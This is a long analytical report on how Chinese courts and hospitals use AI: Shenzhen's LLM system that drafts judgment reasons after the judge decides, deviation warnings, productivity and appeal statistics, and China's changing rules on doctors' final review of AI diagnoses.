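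In *从经验理性到数字理性* (2024), Xiao, Ji and Niu, three judges at a Shanghai district court, identify problems with the data and algorithms behind similar-case search. They propose building the search around the Supreme People's Court's own case database and adding warnings when a draft deviates from past cases. Better data should reduce false alarms, but judges would still have an incentive to stay below the threshold for a warning.

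Some proposed remedies would change the procedure instead. Wu and Lin suggest that judges form an opinion before they consult AI, and that the defence have access to the same tools. Wu Yuhao would respect the discretion of judges who stay near the norm and concentrate on the few who depart from it markedly. This seems better than questioning every unusual sentence, because a single short sentence may reflect an unusual defendant, but a pattern of short sentences across hundreds of a judge's cases is harder to explain that way.

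Who reads the explanation also matters. Liu (2026), in *The Reason-Giving Obligation of Differentiated Judgments and Its Logical Elaboration*, argues that a judgment can legitimately differ from those in similar cases, and treats giving reasons for the difference as an obligation. When those reasons are in the judgment, the parties can read them and an appeal court can test them. Explaining only to a division head provides neither protection, and the judge mainly learns what the division head will accept.

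### Use in 2025 and 2026

These tools remain in use. In September 2025 the Blavatnik School listed a fourth version of the 206 System and similar iFlyTek systems in provinces including Anhui, Guizhou and Henan, though not all courts are equally equipped. Wu and Lin wrote in January 2026 that Shanghai was expected to use the 206 System in all its criminal cases. The Blavatnik School also lists Jiangsu's warning platform. Southeast University Law School, whose staff helped build an early-warning system for inconsistent judgments, reported in *The Achievements of Big Data Base in Law School have been Voted* that many courts in the province were already using the system in 2018.

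Shanghai plans to add recommended sentencing ranges for three offences (dangerous driving, obstructing officials and assaulting police) and 11 models that check the consistency of criminal penalties, such as fines for fraud and suspended sentences for intentional injury. Under the tender, the contractor has 12 months to deliver them. Judges could also report poor results with a thumbs-down button and choose a reason from a menu, such as that the cases offered as similar are irrelevant. The reason would be another explanation for rejecting the software's advice, but its purpose would be to correct the software rather than the judge.

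## Shenzhen's courts: AI drafts the reasoning after the judge decides

A deviation warning reaches a judge who has already written a draft, but in Shenzhen, a city of about 18 million people on the border with Hong Kong, AI writes much of the draft. The judge first decides who should win, then an LLM writes the reasons and the judge revises them. The courts use this order to reconcile AI drafting with the reference-only rule, because the judge has ruled, at least provisionally, before the model starts to write.

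### How the courts built the system

The Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court began the project in 2023 with a Chinese company that develops LLMs. John Zhuang Liu, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong who has followed the work from its early days, told Yicai that the court paid for the project and assigned 11 judges to it full time. He compares them to product managers at a technology company because they had to make sure the software suited judges' daily work.

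More judges joined later. Southern Metropolis Daily's *从辅助办案到数智原生* (2026), an article on a white paper that the Shenzhen courts published in September 2026, reports that 40 judges helped to develop the system and more than 300 tested it. The team divided the courts' work into five stages and 85 procedures, and looked for tasks in each that AI could take over. These judges probably made many of the choices that Zheng Xi worries about leaving to technology companies, such as which facts a summary should include. Those choices still affect the parties and the judges outside the team, who did not make them.

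Formal development took seven months. A module that checks applications to open a case began a trial run in January 2024, and on 28 June 2024 the courts launched the full system for all civil and commercial cases in the city. They later added criminal cases and administrative cases, in which people sue the government. The system now covers more than 90% of the types of case in these fields.

The developers started with a leading Chinese LLM of the time and trained it further on legal material. The material included all laws, administrative regulations and judicial interpretations in force, judgments from the public judgments website and the SPC's case database, legal books and papers, and answers from the courts' internal question service. Liu told Yicai that the training data totaled about two trillion Chinese characters at launch, and that the model was about as large as GPT-3.5, an early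 model behind ChatGPT.

The two trillion characters probably include general text that the original model had already learned from. HKU Bulletin's *Technology in the Courtroom* (2025) counts about 100 million Chinese court decisions online, which would have to average 20,000 characters each to reach two trillion. The courts have since upgraded the system's models several times, so the launch figures are a poor guide to what it can do now.

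### Looking up the law before writing

An LLM writes by predicting which words are likely to come next. If a judge asks it for the rule on late interest, it may attach a plausible article number to wording from a different article, because both resemble text in its training data. Shenzhen's developers tried to prevent this with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Before the model writes, the program searches a database of authoritative legal texts and adds the articles it finds to the model's input. The model can then copy the article number and wording instead of reconstructing them, and the judge can trace the citation to its source.

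Liu accepts that RAG cannot eliminate hallucinations but thinks the risk of factual errors in Shenzhen is now very low. He argues that the search is easier because Chinese judges base their reasoning on statutes rather than on earlier judgments. He says LLMs hardly ever hallucinate when they retrieve statutes, and that many judges who have used the system report the same.

The computer scientists Qingyao Ai and Yiqun Liu (2026), of Tsinghua University, are less confident about RAG. They write that drafting methods built on standard RAG often miss relevant material, invent references to statutes and reason badly. They were proposing a better method, so they had a motive to stress the faults of existing ones, and they were criticizing such methods in general rather than Shenzhen's system. *JuDGE* (2025), a standard test of AI-written Chinese judgments, measures accuracy by scoring a draft separately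 on the charges, the prison term, the fine and the legal provisions it cites. Shenzhen's courts have reported no such scores, so judges' impressions are the main evidence.

Searching the statutes also does little to prevent factual mistakes. In the earlier example of a loan summary that omits a repayment of 20,000 yuan, the missing information is in the bank records. The model could cite every article correctly and still produce a draft that makes the borrower pay too much.

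### From filing to closing a case

The system assists with much more than drafting. The table gives the courts' figures for its use up to 31 August 2026.

| Work | What the system does | Reported use |
|---|---|---|
| Filing | Checks applications to open a case | More than 1.3 million applications |
| Reading the file | Extracts the parties, dates, amounts and evidence; summarises the facts and the disputed issues | 609,000 cases |
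| Hearing | Prepares an outline and suggests questions for the judge to ask | 269,000 times |
| Writing | Drafts the reasons for a judgment, and other documents | 678,000 documents |
| Research | Finds laws, judicial interpretations and reference cases | 22.7 million times |

The summary comes from the parties' claim, defence and evidence. According to the white paper, sorting through a file could once take a whole day but now takes tens of minutes in some situations, and the judge then checks and corrects the result.

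The court expects the suggested questions to help less experienced judges most, but senior judges also use the system at hearings. China Daily's *Judiciary embraces AI for efficiency* (2025) describes a loan dispute in which the system alerted Fu Luqi, a senior judge, to discrepancies between loan agreements. According to Newsgd, a Guangdong news site, the system also compared the two sides' statements during the trial and flagged further ambiguities, which led Fu to ask more pointed questions. The long-running dispute ended after one hearing. Fu chose this example, so it is weak evidence of how often the questions help.

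In 2026 the courts added agents, which are programs that use an LLM to plan a series of steps and carry them out. A judge can ask an agent about a case, and it chooses which parts of the file to consult before it answers. Some agents specialise in one type of dispute and can extract the relevant facts, do legal calculations and analyse the case. In a loan case, for example, an agent might calculate the interest owed after each repayment. Others handle routine procedure. They remind the judge of the next step and, once the judge confirms, produce procedural documents and archive finished cases.

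A judge may find an agent's answer harder to check than a citation, because an early mistake carries through to later steps. If the agent misses a repayment when it extracts the facts, it will calculate interest on the wrong balance, and a judge who checks only the arithmetic will not find the mistake.

### Decide, draft, revise

According to *How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2025), judges use the drafting function after making an initial decision. The model writes reasons for that decision, and the judge revises them to produce the final judgment.

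Suppose a woman transferred 200,000 yuan to a friend who ran a shop. The friend paid her 2,000 yuan a month for a year, and then the shop closed. She claims the money was a loan, and the friend claims it was a failed investment. The judge decides it was an investment and enters that conclusion. The model then writes several paragraphs that apply the law to the evidence and explain why her claim fails. The judge corrects and adds to them, then signs the judgment.

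The courts designed the system so that the judge decides before the AI drafts. Under their rules, the judge must determine the facts, the law and the result, and the system may not offer a conclusion with one click. The system also records its analysis, the points at which the judge made a decision, and users' actions. The SPC's 2022 Opinions do not clearly require such a detailed record. Shenzhen's courts have also appointed a full-time safety officer who can review the system independently and veto it, a stronger power than the Opinions guarantee to an ethics committee. Southern Metropolis Daily does not report whether a litigant or an appeal judge can see the records.

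Liu expects the three steps to stay the same for at least ten years, because AI cannot yet judge facts and because a judge must answer for the ruling. The technical reason is the weaker one. *JUSTICE* (2026) describes an experimental drafting system in which the model itself formed a preliminary conclusion before writing the judgment, and reports that this step was critical to the quality of the result. In Shenzhen the judge supplies that conclusion. A court could let the software do this, though perhaps not reliably, so the first step belongs to the judge mainly because the rules require it. Liu thinks the rules on responsibility would keep AI in an auxiliary role even if it could weigh complex evidence.

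AI can also affect the judge's decision before it drafts any reasons, because the judge may start from an AI summary and a list of disputed issues rather than the raw file. In the shop case, if the summary gave the total of 24,000 yuan but left out that the friend paid in equal monthly sums, the judge would be more likely to see an investment. Yicai reports that some people inside the courts worry that AI could go beyond assistance and affect the decision itself when it drafts judgments and suggests how to rule.

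Liu interviewed about 20 judges and developers between July and November 2024, and has kept in touch with them since. The interviews were well suited to finding out how people worked with a new tool, but less suited to measuring how common each way of working was. Even if all 20 were judges, they would be less than 2% of the 1,173 judges China Daily counts in Shenzhen. They also described only the first five months, before the courts had agents. A judge who says "I decide first" may be right about the order but not know how much the summary influenced the decision.

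### Could fluent reasons entrench a mistake?

Liu and Li worry that the three steps may strengthen a judge's first mistake, an effect Liu calls an "echo of bias". This differs from automation bias, in which people follow a machine, because the model starts with the judge's conclusion and writes an orderly argument for it, using the facts that fit. Reading that argument may make the judge more confident in the conclusion without teaching them anything new.

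In the shop case, a judge who wrote the reasons unaided would have to explain why an investor received exactly 2,000 yuan every month, however well the shop was doing, when that looks more like interest at 1% a month. The judge might struggle to do so, go back to the evidence and decide that the money was a loan after all. An LLM could easily describe the payments as regular distributions of profit, and the judge might sign after correcting only a date. Liu told HKU Bulletin that it is "pretty easy to direct the model to write anything you want".

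On this account, a better model could make the problem worse, because a polished argument would hide a weak conclusion that a judge might notice if the argument were clumsy. Reducing hallucinations would not help, because the reasons in the shop case need not misstate the law.

This is still a hypothesis, which Liu and Li drew from behavioural science and tested in an experiment with real judges. The results were mixed. Liu told Yicai in June 2026 that there was not yet enough evidence to confirm it, and described it mostly as a researcher's concern.

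The effect might be small, since judges have long decided cases before writing their reasons, and many have assistants who draft for them. A judge who gives the shop case to an assistant also misses the chance to discover the problem while writing. However, an assistant may say that the monthly payments don't fit, whereas a model told to justify a result may simply do so. A court could also try asking the model for the losing side's best argument before the judge signs.

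Liu supports the system and thinks its wider use would carry small risks and large benefits. He points out that many judges in China and abroad already use commercial LLMs such as DeepSeek or ChatGPT privately. He would rather give them a tool inside the court's own network, where case files are less likely to leak and the model can search authoritative sources. That is a good reason not to leave judges to find their own software, but mistakes could still become entrenched, because an internal model can write one-sided reasons as easily as a public one.

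Liu's main safeguard is public scrutiny, and he wants the courts to put all their judgments online. They published 19.2 million in 2020, only about 5 million in 2023, and nearly 11 million in 2025. Publishing more would let outsiders look for weak reasoning across many cases. But a published judgment contains only the final text, so readers could not tell which paragraphs the model wrote or whether the judge had doubted the result.

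### 744 cases per judge

By the end of August 2026 the system had assisted with more than 700,000 cases, up from just over 600,000 in the figures the court gave in June. "Assisted" might cover both a case in which the system drafted all of the reasons and one in which it only indexed the file.

William Zheng reports in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* that Shenzhen's judges handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than in 2024 and 261 more than the average for Guangdong province.

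A judge who works 2,000 hours a year (250 eight-hour days) would have had about 4.0 hours for each of 495 cases in 2024 and about 2.7 hours for each of 744 cases in 2025. That time covers the file, the hearing, any discussion with colleagues and the judgment. Longer hours may explain part of the increase in cases but probably not all of it, because 744 cases at 4.0 hours each would take about 3,000 hours, or 12 hours every working day.

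Faster drafting could account for much of the 80 minutes saved per case. China Daily reports that the system cut the time to prepare a document from an hour to less than five minutes, which presumably doesn't include checking the draft. Checking it against the evidence reduces the saving, so courts save the most time when judges do little of it. If a judge spends 20 minutes checking, the saving falls from 55 minutes to 35.

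The increase of 249 cases per judge also depends on how the courts count judges and cases. They closed 773,828 cases in 2025, which implies about 1,040 judges at 744 cases each. In January 2025 China Daily reported 1,173 judges, more than 700,000 cases a year and nearly 600 cases per judge, well above the 495 implied for 2024. If Shenzhen had 1,173 judges throughout, they closed about 660 cases each in 2025, only 10% more than the earlier 600. The two sets of figures may cover different judges or different kinds of case, so 10% is not a better estimate than 50%. A reliable comparison would need a clear definition of who counts as a judge.

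China Daily reports that in the system's first three months, from July to September 2024, the courts closed 31% more civil and commercial cases, and the monthly average per judge rose by 48.5%, from 33 to 49. If both figures compare the same periods, about 12% fewer judges were handling these cases, which would explain some of the rise per judge.

Better counting would still not isolate the effect of AI, because the courts changed other things at the same time. In the white paper, they also credit better trial management, specialised handling of particular kinds of case, and efforts to motivate staff. The mix of cases may also have changed, and a judge who receives more standard loan cases will close more cases with or without AI. Courts nationwide, most of which did not have Shenzhen's system, also concluded 8.9% more cases in 2025, according to the SPC. To separate these causes, researchers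 would need to compare similar judges with and without the system over the same period. Shenzhen launched it for civil and commercial cases across the whole city on one day, which left no comparison group within the city.

### Appeals, reversals and edits

Shenzhen's appeal figures are more useful for judging quality than the number of closed cases, which includes wrong judgments as well as right ones. According to the white paper, the appeal rate fell by 48%, and the rate at which appeal judges changed a judgment or sent it back for retrial fell by 65%.

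These large improvements are evidence against the simplest fear, that judges are rushing out bad judgments which appeal courts then have to correct. However, Southern Metropolis Daily does not give the starting rates or the period of comparison. A 65% fall could mean that reversals dropped from 100 in every 1,000 cases to 35, or from 10 to 3.5. A larger share of simple cases would also reduce both rates.

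The appeal figures are also not fully independent of the system. The Shenzhen Intermediate Court, which built the system, hears appeals from the city's district courts. Its judges have the same software and may read a summary with the same omission that misled the first judge. Well-written reasons could also persuade a losing party not to appeal, or an appeal judge to uphold the ruling, even if the result was wrong. The woman in the shop case, for example, may give up if she reads a confident explanation of why her loan was an investment. Appeals could therefore fall because the judgments improved or merely because the reasons became more convincing.

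The courts have reported no figures on how much judges edit the drafts, though they could probably produce some, since the system records what its users do. The share of the model's text that remains in the signed judgment would be a useful but limited measure, because a judge who has checked a good draft carefully may leave it alone. How often judges change the result after reading the draft would be more informative. For example, if judges who write their own reasons reversed their first decision in three cases out of 100, and judges with similar cases who use the model did so in one, that would be fairly strong evidence that AI drafting entrenches first decisions.

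### Which judges find it useful

Many of Shenzhen's judges resisted the system at first because it took effort to learn. According to Liu, most changed their minds once they found that it saved time, and they now use it often.

Some judges with long, complicated files are enthusiastic about the system. A senior judge who handles company disputes told Liu that he overlooked details even when he took careful notes, "but AI doesn't forget". The summaries help with this as much as the drafting does, provided the system picked up the detail.

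Judges who specialise in small loans are the least interested in AI drafting. Their cases rarely call for complex reasoning, so a program that writes reasons saves them little work. This weakens the case for AI drafting, since courts handle so many loan disputes. These judges may gain more from tools that extract amounts and complete standard documents.

Judges disagree about how useful AI is in complex cases. One judge told Liu that it was not very useful when a case was either too simple or too complex, but some judges with years of experience in company law have used the model to write reasons in many complex cases. The disagreement may partly reflect skill in using the software. A vice-president of one court worried that AI would widen the gap between judges who are good at using it and their colleagues. If a court compared its judges by the number of cases they closed, the wider gap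 would put pressure on the slower ones to accept more of what the model writes.

### The pilot in 23 courts

The SPC has set up a centre in Shenzhen to develop AI for courts nationwide and has built functions of the Shenzhen system into the national case-handling platform. 百姓关注 reported in September 2026 that 23 courts in 11 provinces, all intermediate or basic, were testing these functions, and that the SPC planned to gradually extend the pilot nationwide. The 23 make up less than 1% of China's courts. The SPC said in November that the pilot had achieved initial results but gave no figures. It is still drafting the rules for later stages.

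Liu expects the expansion to be expensive. Judges elsewhere will have to learn a new way of working, as Shenzhen's did, and some courts in central and western China still lack the equipment or have not moved fully to electronic files. Many of these courts also have lighter workloads, and Liu questions whether they need the system enough to justify the computing costs. AsiaNews' *In Shenzhen, AI improves court performance by 50 per cent* raises the concern that without uniform national standards, AI could widen the differences between regions.

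A gradual expansion would also let the SPC compare courts that have the system with courts still waiting for it, which Shenzhen's citywide launch ruled out. The SPC could choose the next courts by lot from those with suitable equipment and use the same definitions of a judge and a closed case for both groups. Judges from outside each court could also reread a sample of judgments without knowing which ones AI had helped to write.

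## AI in hospital diagnosis: the doctor must make the final diagnosis

In hospitals, software usually marks a scan before a doctor reads it, and does so within seconds. Only the doctor's conclusion counts as the diagnosis, but the doctor has often seen the software's answer before reaching it. In Shenzhen's courts, by contrast, the judge must decide before the AI writes anything.

China's health ministry wrote a reference-only rule for AI diagnosis in 2017, five years before the SPC wrote one for the courts. The ministry was much stricter about who could review the AI's output, but its standard lasted only until 2022.

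### Two doctors with five years' experience

The ministry had already put AI-assisted diagnosis and treatment on its 2015 list of restricted medical technologies, in the same group as stem cell transplants and proton therapy. These technologies worked, but they were difficult and risky enough that only hospitals with suitable staff and equipment should use them.

The standard that followed, *人工智能辅助诊断技术管理规范* (2017), covered diagnostic software with a major influence on clinical decisions, such as which treatment a patient receives or whether to perform an invasive procedure. It did not cover AI built into a scanner or other device. Doctors could use the output only for assistance and reference, and a qualified clinical doctor had to make the final diagnosis.

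This resembles the SPC's Article 5, but the 2017 standard also required at least two doctors, each with five or more years' experience in the relevant speciality, to make the decision and issue the diagnostic opinion. The person operating the software needed five years' experience too.

A second doctor helps most when both doctors judge the case separately. Suppose each doctor notices 80% of the software's mistakes. If they work independently, 4% of the mistakes get past both (20% of 20%), compared with 20% if the second doctor trusts the first. The ministry did not require separate readings, so the benefit depended on how each hospital arranged the work.

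The rules required doctors to hold at least the rank of attending physician, one step above resident, and to complete six months' training at a hospital chosen by the provincial health authority. The training had to include 20 hours of theory and 20 AI-assisted diagnoses under an instructor, and it ended with an examination. Senior doctors could skip the training if they had 15 years of clinical experience and had done at least 300 AI-assisted diagnoses in the previous five years without a serious incident.

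If the software makes a serious mistake in one case out of 50, a trainee with only 20 cases has about a two-in-three chance of finishing the course without encountering one. Hospitals also had to keep and report data on every case, follow up their patients and undergo assessments that included the accuracy of their diagnoses. These records could have shown how often the software and the doctors were wrong. The SPC's Opinions don't clearly require any court to record how often such errors occur.

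### How the standard lapsed

On 30 March 2022 the NHC issued a new list of restricted technologies, *国家限制类技术目录（2022年版）*, and repealed the 2017 package that included the standard. Inner Mongolia's health commission (2022) forwarded the new list to its hospitals that May. AI-assisted diagnosis is not among the 12 entries. "AI-assisted treatment" is, but the NHC defines this as surgery with robotic systems.

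A province could still have restricted AI-assisted diagnosis locally. Anhui's health commission (2022), in *安徽省限制类技术目录和临床应用管理规范（2022年版）*, reviewed the five technologies that had left the national list and kept three on its own restricted list, all surgical, but not AI-assisted diagnosis.

The 2017 standard is therefore no longer a national requirement. Under the NHC's 2018 rules on medical technology, each hospital manages its own use of any technology that the NHC has neither banned nor restricted. The hospital bears the main responsibility for that use, and its head is the first person responsible. A hospital may keep the two-doctor rule as its own policy, or let one doctor with a week's training do the review.

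Only doctors may make a diagnosis even after the repeal, because the licensing law also requires this, and the NHC's 2022 rules on online treatment still bar AI from replacing a doctor. The repeal removed the requirements for a second doctor, years of experience, training and data, which had made a doctor's review likely to be good. The NHC explained only that it had revised the list based on how hospitals were using the technologies. It may have concluded that imaging software had become too ordinary to be on the same list as proton therapy, which is reasonable, since few hospitals could spare two experienced doctors every time a program marked a scan.

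### From the scanner to the signature

Suppose a 58-year-old man with a persistent cough has a chest CT, which produces several hundred images. AI software searches them, marks two possible lung nodules, and gives their position and size. It may also move the scan up the queue. Peng Tao, a vice-president of the First Affiliated Hospital of Guangxi Medical University, described such uses in Xinhua's *AI赋能医保影像* (2026). In screening, doctors would read the most suspicious scans first, and the software's findings would go into the imaging report in a fixed format.

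A radiologist then opens the scan and rejects one mark, which turns out to be a blood vessel seen end-on. The other looks like a real nodule. The radiologist should also look for what the software did not mark, including things it was not built to find. A program trained on lung nodules may miss a cracked rib or an enlarged lymph node.

The radiologist then writes the report, or corrects the software's draft if there is one, and signs it. In larger departments, a senior colleague often checks it too. The doctor who ordered the scan reads the report alongside the man's symptoms, smoking history and blood tests, and makes the clinical diagnosis. In a well-staffed hospital, two or three doctors may therefore review a case after the software marks the scan and before the patient is treated, even without the 2017 standard.

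The weak point is the software's draft report. If the software misses a third nodule and writes "no abnormality" for the left lung, that sentence stays in the report unless someone deletes it. The radiologist's signature doesn't show how long they spent on the left lung.

*AI赋能千行百业一线观察│AI诊疗（上）* (Yang Yuyun, 2026) describes how Zhujiang Hospital in Guangzhou typically handles a patient who arrives at night with a sudden headache. Five to ten seconds after the CT images reach the server, the software marks a suspected brain haemorrhage and alerts the doctor on duty, who checks the finding and starts urgent treatment. The diagnostic opinion is ready less than five minutes after the scan. Hong Guobin, the head of imaging, said that finding the bleed by eye would take at least ten minutes longer. But if the software misses a bleed, it raises no alert, and that patient may wait longer than before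 while the doctor deals with flagged patients first.

### What the hospitals report

Hong also told Yang that with AI the hospital's rate of missed lung nodules had fallen by about 18%, and that doctors spent 40% less time on the initial reading. Both figures come from the head of the department that uses the software. Hong did not say what the original rate was, how many scans were included or how the department determined that a nodule had been missed.

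The effect of an 18% fall in missed nodules depends heavily on how many doctors missed before. It would cut 50 misses in every 1,000 nodules to 41, but ten to about eight. Hong also did not say how many harmless spots the software marks, a number that usually rises when software misses fewer nodules. The 40% time saving applies only to the first pass through the images, and doctors may spend some of the time saved dismissing false alarms.

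I expect a searching tool to both save time and reduce misses, since the software does the tedious part. Whether the gain lasts depends on how the hospital uses the time saved. A radiologist who spends it on difficult scans will probably miss less. If the department fills it with more patients, the radiologist will be under the same time pressure as before and may be tempted to rely on the software.

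In Ju County, Shandong, an elderly patient with chest pain and a slight cough had a CT scan at a township health centre, where the doctor saw nothing clearly wrong. Software at the county hospital analysed the same scan remotely and found a 3-millimetre nodule. The patient had surgery and recovered well, according to Zhan Xiangxin, a vice-president of the county hospital. Yang does not report what the surgeons found. Nodules that small are common and mostly harmless, so a program that finds every one will also lead to more scans, and perhaps operations, for some healthy people.

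Dou Dou, a dentist at Sichuan University's West China dental hospital, says in *AI医疗迅猛发展 如何优化就医格局* (Dong Xiaohong, 2026) that AI helps young doctors but still has a lot of room for improvement on complex cases. A colleague there put the accuracy of its image recognition at 80% to 90%. At that level, a doctor who approved every result would sign off on a mistake in 10% to 20% of cases.

### The 2025 opinions: targets first

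Three years after the NHC dropped the standard, it and four other government bodies issued opinions on "AI + healthcare" (2025), dated 20 October and published on 4 November. The opinions aim to bring AI into use across most of healthcare. They list 24 kinds of use, from reading scans to managing blood supplies, and set targets for two dates.

| | By 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Primary care | AI assistance with diagnosis and treatment in wide use | AI assistance in nearly all institutions |
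| Hospitals of the second grade and above | AI support for specialists' decisions in wide use | AI-assisted imaging and decision support in general use |
| Groundwork | High-quality datasets; LLMs and agents for particular diseases | A largely complete set of standards |

China grades its hospitals from one to three, so the second row covers mid-sized hospitals as well as the largest. The first row includes community and village clinics, according to Xinhua's *Chinese authorities call for broader AI application in health sector* (2025). Some regions have set earlier dates. In *自治区鼓励推动“人工智能+医疗卫生”建设应用发展实施方案（2026-2028年）*, Xinjiang's health commission plans to promote AI diagnosis and image reading as a routine part of primary care by 2028.

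These targets are for coverage. The five bodies set no minimum accuracy for the software and no limit on the errors that doctors let through. A clinic could presumably count towards the 2030 total once it had the software, even if its doctor never used it. The standards are also not due to be largely complete until 2030, when nearly all clinics should already have AI.

Under the opinions' chapter on supervision, regulators are to sort AI products by user, purpose and risk, and write assessment standards for each class. They are also to encourage the registration of medical LLMs, test them, and monitor development, approval and use. The strongest wording is "penetrating supervision" of medical quality, privacy and data security, which suggests that officials should inspect the systems themselves as well as their paperwork. But the chapter contains no penalties, and it leaves the classes and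 tests to be defined in later documents.

The text says almost nothing about responsibility. It calls for clear duties among regulators, but no clause states who is responsible for a diagnosis that a doctor made with AI. It also does not repeat the 2017 sentence reserving the final diagnosis for a doctor. The closest it comes is the word "assist", which appears in almost every clinical use on the list. The older rules fill some of the gap, since the doctor still needs a licence and the hospital still bears the main responsibility for the technology it uses. How a court would divide compensation among the doctor, the hospital and the software's maker is a separate question.

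At the national legislature's session in March 2026, delegates and medical experts asked for clearer accountability (Qian, *Delegates Urge Stronger Oversight of AI in Healthcare at Two Sessions*, 2026). In June, a national standards committee published a draft security guideline for AI in healthcare, under which physicians remain the decision-makers (*TC260 Seeks Comments on Guidelines for the Security of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, 2026).

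### The 2026 guidelines on imaging research

The fullest recent statement of the doctor's role is in *人工智能医学影像研究伦理指引* (2026), a set of guidelines on research into AI medical imaging. The medical ethics subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Ethics Committee wrote the guidelines. The science ministry posted them online on 27 August, according to Science and Technology Daily.

The subcommittee restored the principle, missing from the NHC's opinions, that a doctor must make the final diagnosis and treatment plan, so that people keep ultimate control and responsibility. The doctor must draw on professional knowledge and the patient's circumstances. This describes the doctor's task a little better than the word "reference" does. A doctor who approves the software's finding without considering the patient has not followed the guidelines.

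The guidelines also give patients a right that litigants lack under the SPC's Opinions. Patients have the right to know what part AI plays in their care, along with its risks and limits, and to decide whether to accept it. Refusals could be awkward to handle if a hospital's software analyses every scan as soon as it reaches the server, because a patient who refuses AI would need a radiologist who can open the images without the software's marks.

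The subcommittee wanted researchers, hospitals, doctors, companies and regulators each to have defined duties, but did not say what those duties should be. It also wanted results that others can trace and audit. It asked for tests on different equipment, in different hospitals and on different groups of people, and for continued checks after launch in case a model's performance drifts.

Like other ethics guidelines, the document is not binding. It is about research, including clinical trials and the step from trial to use, so it may not cover a patient whose local hospital bought an approved product years ago. However, its passage on patients' rights refers broadly to diagnosis and treatment.

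### DeepSeek in the consulting room

Doctors use imaging software to answer a narrow question about an image. An LLM can take a patient's history, summarise old records, suggest diagnoses and draft the notes, so the doctor has far more to check.

Hospitals rushed to install DeepSeek in early 2025, and specialists in medicine, law and ethics quickly wrote advice for them, published as *医疗机构部署DeepSeek专家共识* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025). According to Shenzhen's health commission, an institute of the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences convened the drafting, and the advice was released at a Beijing technology forum on 29 March. Most of the experts came from leading hospitals, but some worked for an imaging company, the online health company JD Health or the computer maker Lenovo, all of which have an interest in hospitals buying AI.

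The consensus acknowledges the risk of hallucination. Hospitals should take great care when using AI for prescriptions, treatment plans, reports and records awaiting a final signature, treat the output as auxiliary and have qualified staff confirm it. Staff should pass a written and a practical examination before they use the system, partly so that they do not rely on it too much. Hospitals should compare the model's diagnoses with a more reliable result, such as a pathology result, and be ready to read scans without the system if it fails.

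The advice is looser than the 2017 standard. Cao and colleagues set no required hours of training or years of experience and no pass mark for the model, and hospitals don't have to follow the advice. They also overstated what DeepSeek could do by suggesting that it could mark tumours and fractures on scans. Its main models at the time, V3 and R1, worked only with text, so a hospital would have needed other software to read the images.

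Large hospitals have since built their own models. China Daily's *Medical AI deepens roots across hospitals* (2026) describes Med-Go, which doctors at Shanghai's East Hospital developed. Med-Go retrieves a patient's history and offers suggestions while the doctor and patient talk. Duan Tao, who heads obstetrics and gynaecology there, calls it a "third participant" in the room. It is also used in 46 community health centres in the city's Pudong district and more than 30 large hospitals elsewhere.

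West China Hospital in Chengdu told China Daily that its documentation software produced more than 1.1 million medical records in 2025 and saved doctors more than 300,000 hours, or about 16 minutes per record. If a record used to take 20 minutes, the doctor now has about four to read the draft, compare it with what the patient said and correct it. The hospital did not publish the original time or the number of corrections, so the actual review time is unknown.

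A mistake in a record can also affect later care. If the draft records "my brother is allergic to penicillin" as the patient's own allergy, the next doctor and the next program to use the record will treat it as established.

### "A doctor confirms every output"

Online platforms make the strongest promises about review. Wang Shirui, the founder of Future Doctor, told Yang that a human doctor must check and confirm all output from the company's AI and bears final responsibility. The company sorts patients into four levels. AI conducts the first interview, full-time online doctors treat common illnesses with AI's help, specialists from top hospitals take moderately complex cases, and teams of experts take the hardest.

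Future Doctor handled 2.3 million cases in a year by this method. Nobody can work out how long each review takes, because Wang did not give the number of doctors. If each doctor works 2,000 hours a year, or 120,000 minutes, 20 doctors could give each case about one minute, which is enough time to approve a summary but hardly enough to question it. With 100 doctors, each review could take five minutes, and with 500 it could take 26.

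JD Health has published even less that would help. Its partner doctors reported that AI let them see three to five additional complex cases a day, but the company did not tell Yang the total number of cases or how many doctors were involved. A regulator could ask every platform for both figures, and for the share of outputs that doctors change. If a platform's doctors changed only one output in 10,000, either the software would be extremely accurate or the doctors would not be checking it carefully, and reviewing a small sample of cases would show which.

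Even a long review by the doctor may start too late if AI has already questioned the patient. Global Times' *From cure to care* (2026) describes a model in which AI assesses the patient by phone and the doctor receives a structured summary before the patient arrives. The doctor can check whether the summary is consistent, but it is harder to notice a question that the AI never asked, just as a judge reading a summary of a loan file may not notice a missing repayment. A doctor who sees the patient in person can at least ask the questions again.

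### The village doctor as reviewer

In primary clinics, the main difficulty is probably that doctors may not know enough to find errors in the model's output, rather than that they lack time to check it. Another company told Yang that its model served about 10,000 clinics and produced more than 30,000 records and reports a day. That is roughly three per clinic, few enough for a doctor to read carefully.

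Many village doctors hold only the rural certificate and work alone. Under the 2017 standard, their clinics could not have used diagnostic AI, because they had no second doctor with five years in the speciality and often no attending physician. The 2030 target would therefore have been unattainable. The NHC removed the reviewer requirements, and three years later it set out to bring AI to the places that had been furthest from meeting them.

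Suppose a 62-year-old woman who is having a heart attack comes to a village clinic with nausea and pain in her upper abdomen, and the software suggests gastritis. A cardiologist would know that a heart attack can cause these symptoms and would order an ECG. The village doctor, who has seen hundreds of patients with gastritis and few with heart attacks, finds the suggestion sensible and confirms it. Requiring the doctor to make the final diagnosis does not prevent the error in this case, even though the doctor reviews the output honestly.

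False alarms are a greater problem in clinics too, because of the arithmetic. Suppose a program flags 95% of people who have a disease and wrongly flags 10% of those who don't.

| Per 1,000 patients | City hospital | Village clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Have the disease | 300 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 285 | 19 |
| Wrongly flagged | 70 | 98 |
| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 16% |

The program works equally well in both places, but the hospital receives patients whom other doctors already suspect of having the disease, so its flags are right more often there. In the clinic, five out of six flags are wrong. A doctor there who learns from experience will start to ignore them, and one who is afraid to ignore them will send all 117 flagged patients to the county hospital, where 98 of them need no treatment for that disease. The clinic lacks the skill to pick out the other 19.

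### Why AI may still help most there

The obvious reply is that these patients are badly served now, since a village doctor without the software usually has no second opinion. According to Qian, the leading cardiologist Ge Junbo said in March 2026 that AI had already proved its value in grassroots screening. Experts in China Daily's *AI set to boost healthcare industry* (2026) expect AI to standardise diagnosis and narrow the gaps in medical resources. The nodule in Ju County is the kind of case they have in mind, since a township doctor had looked at the scan and seen nothing.

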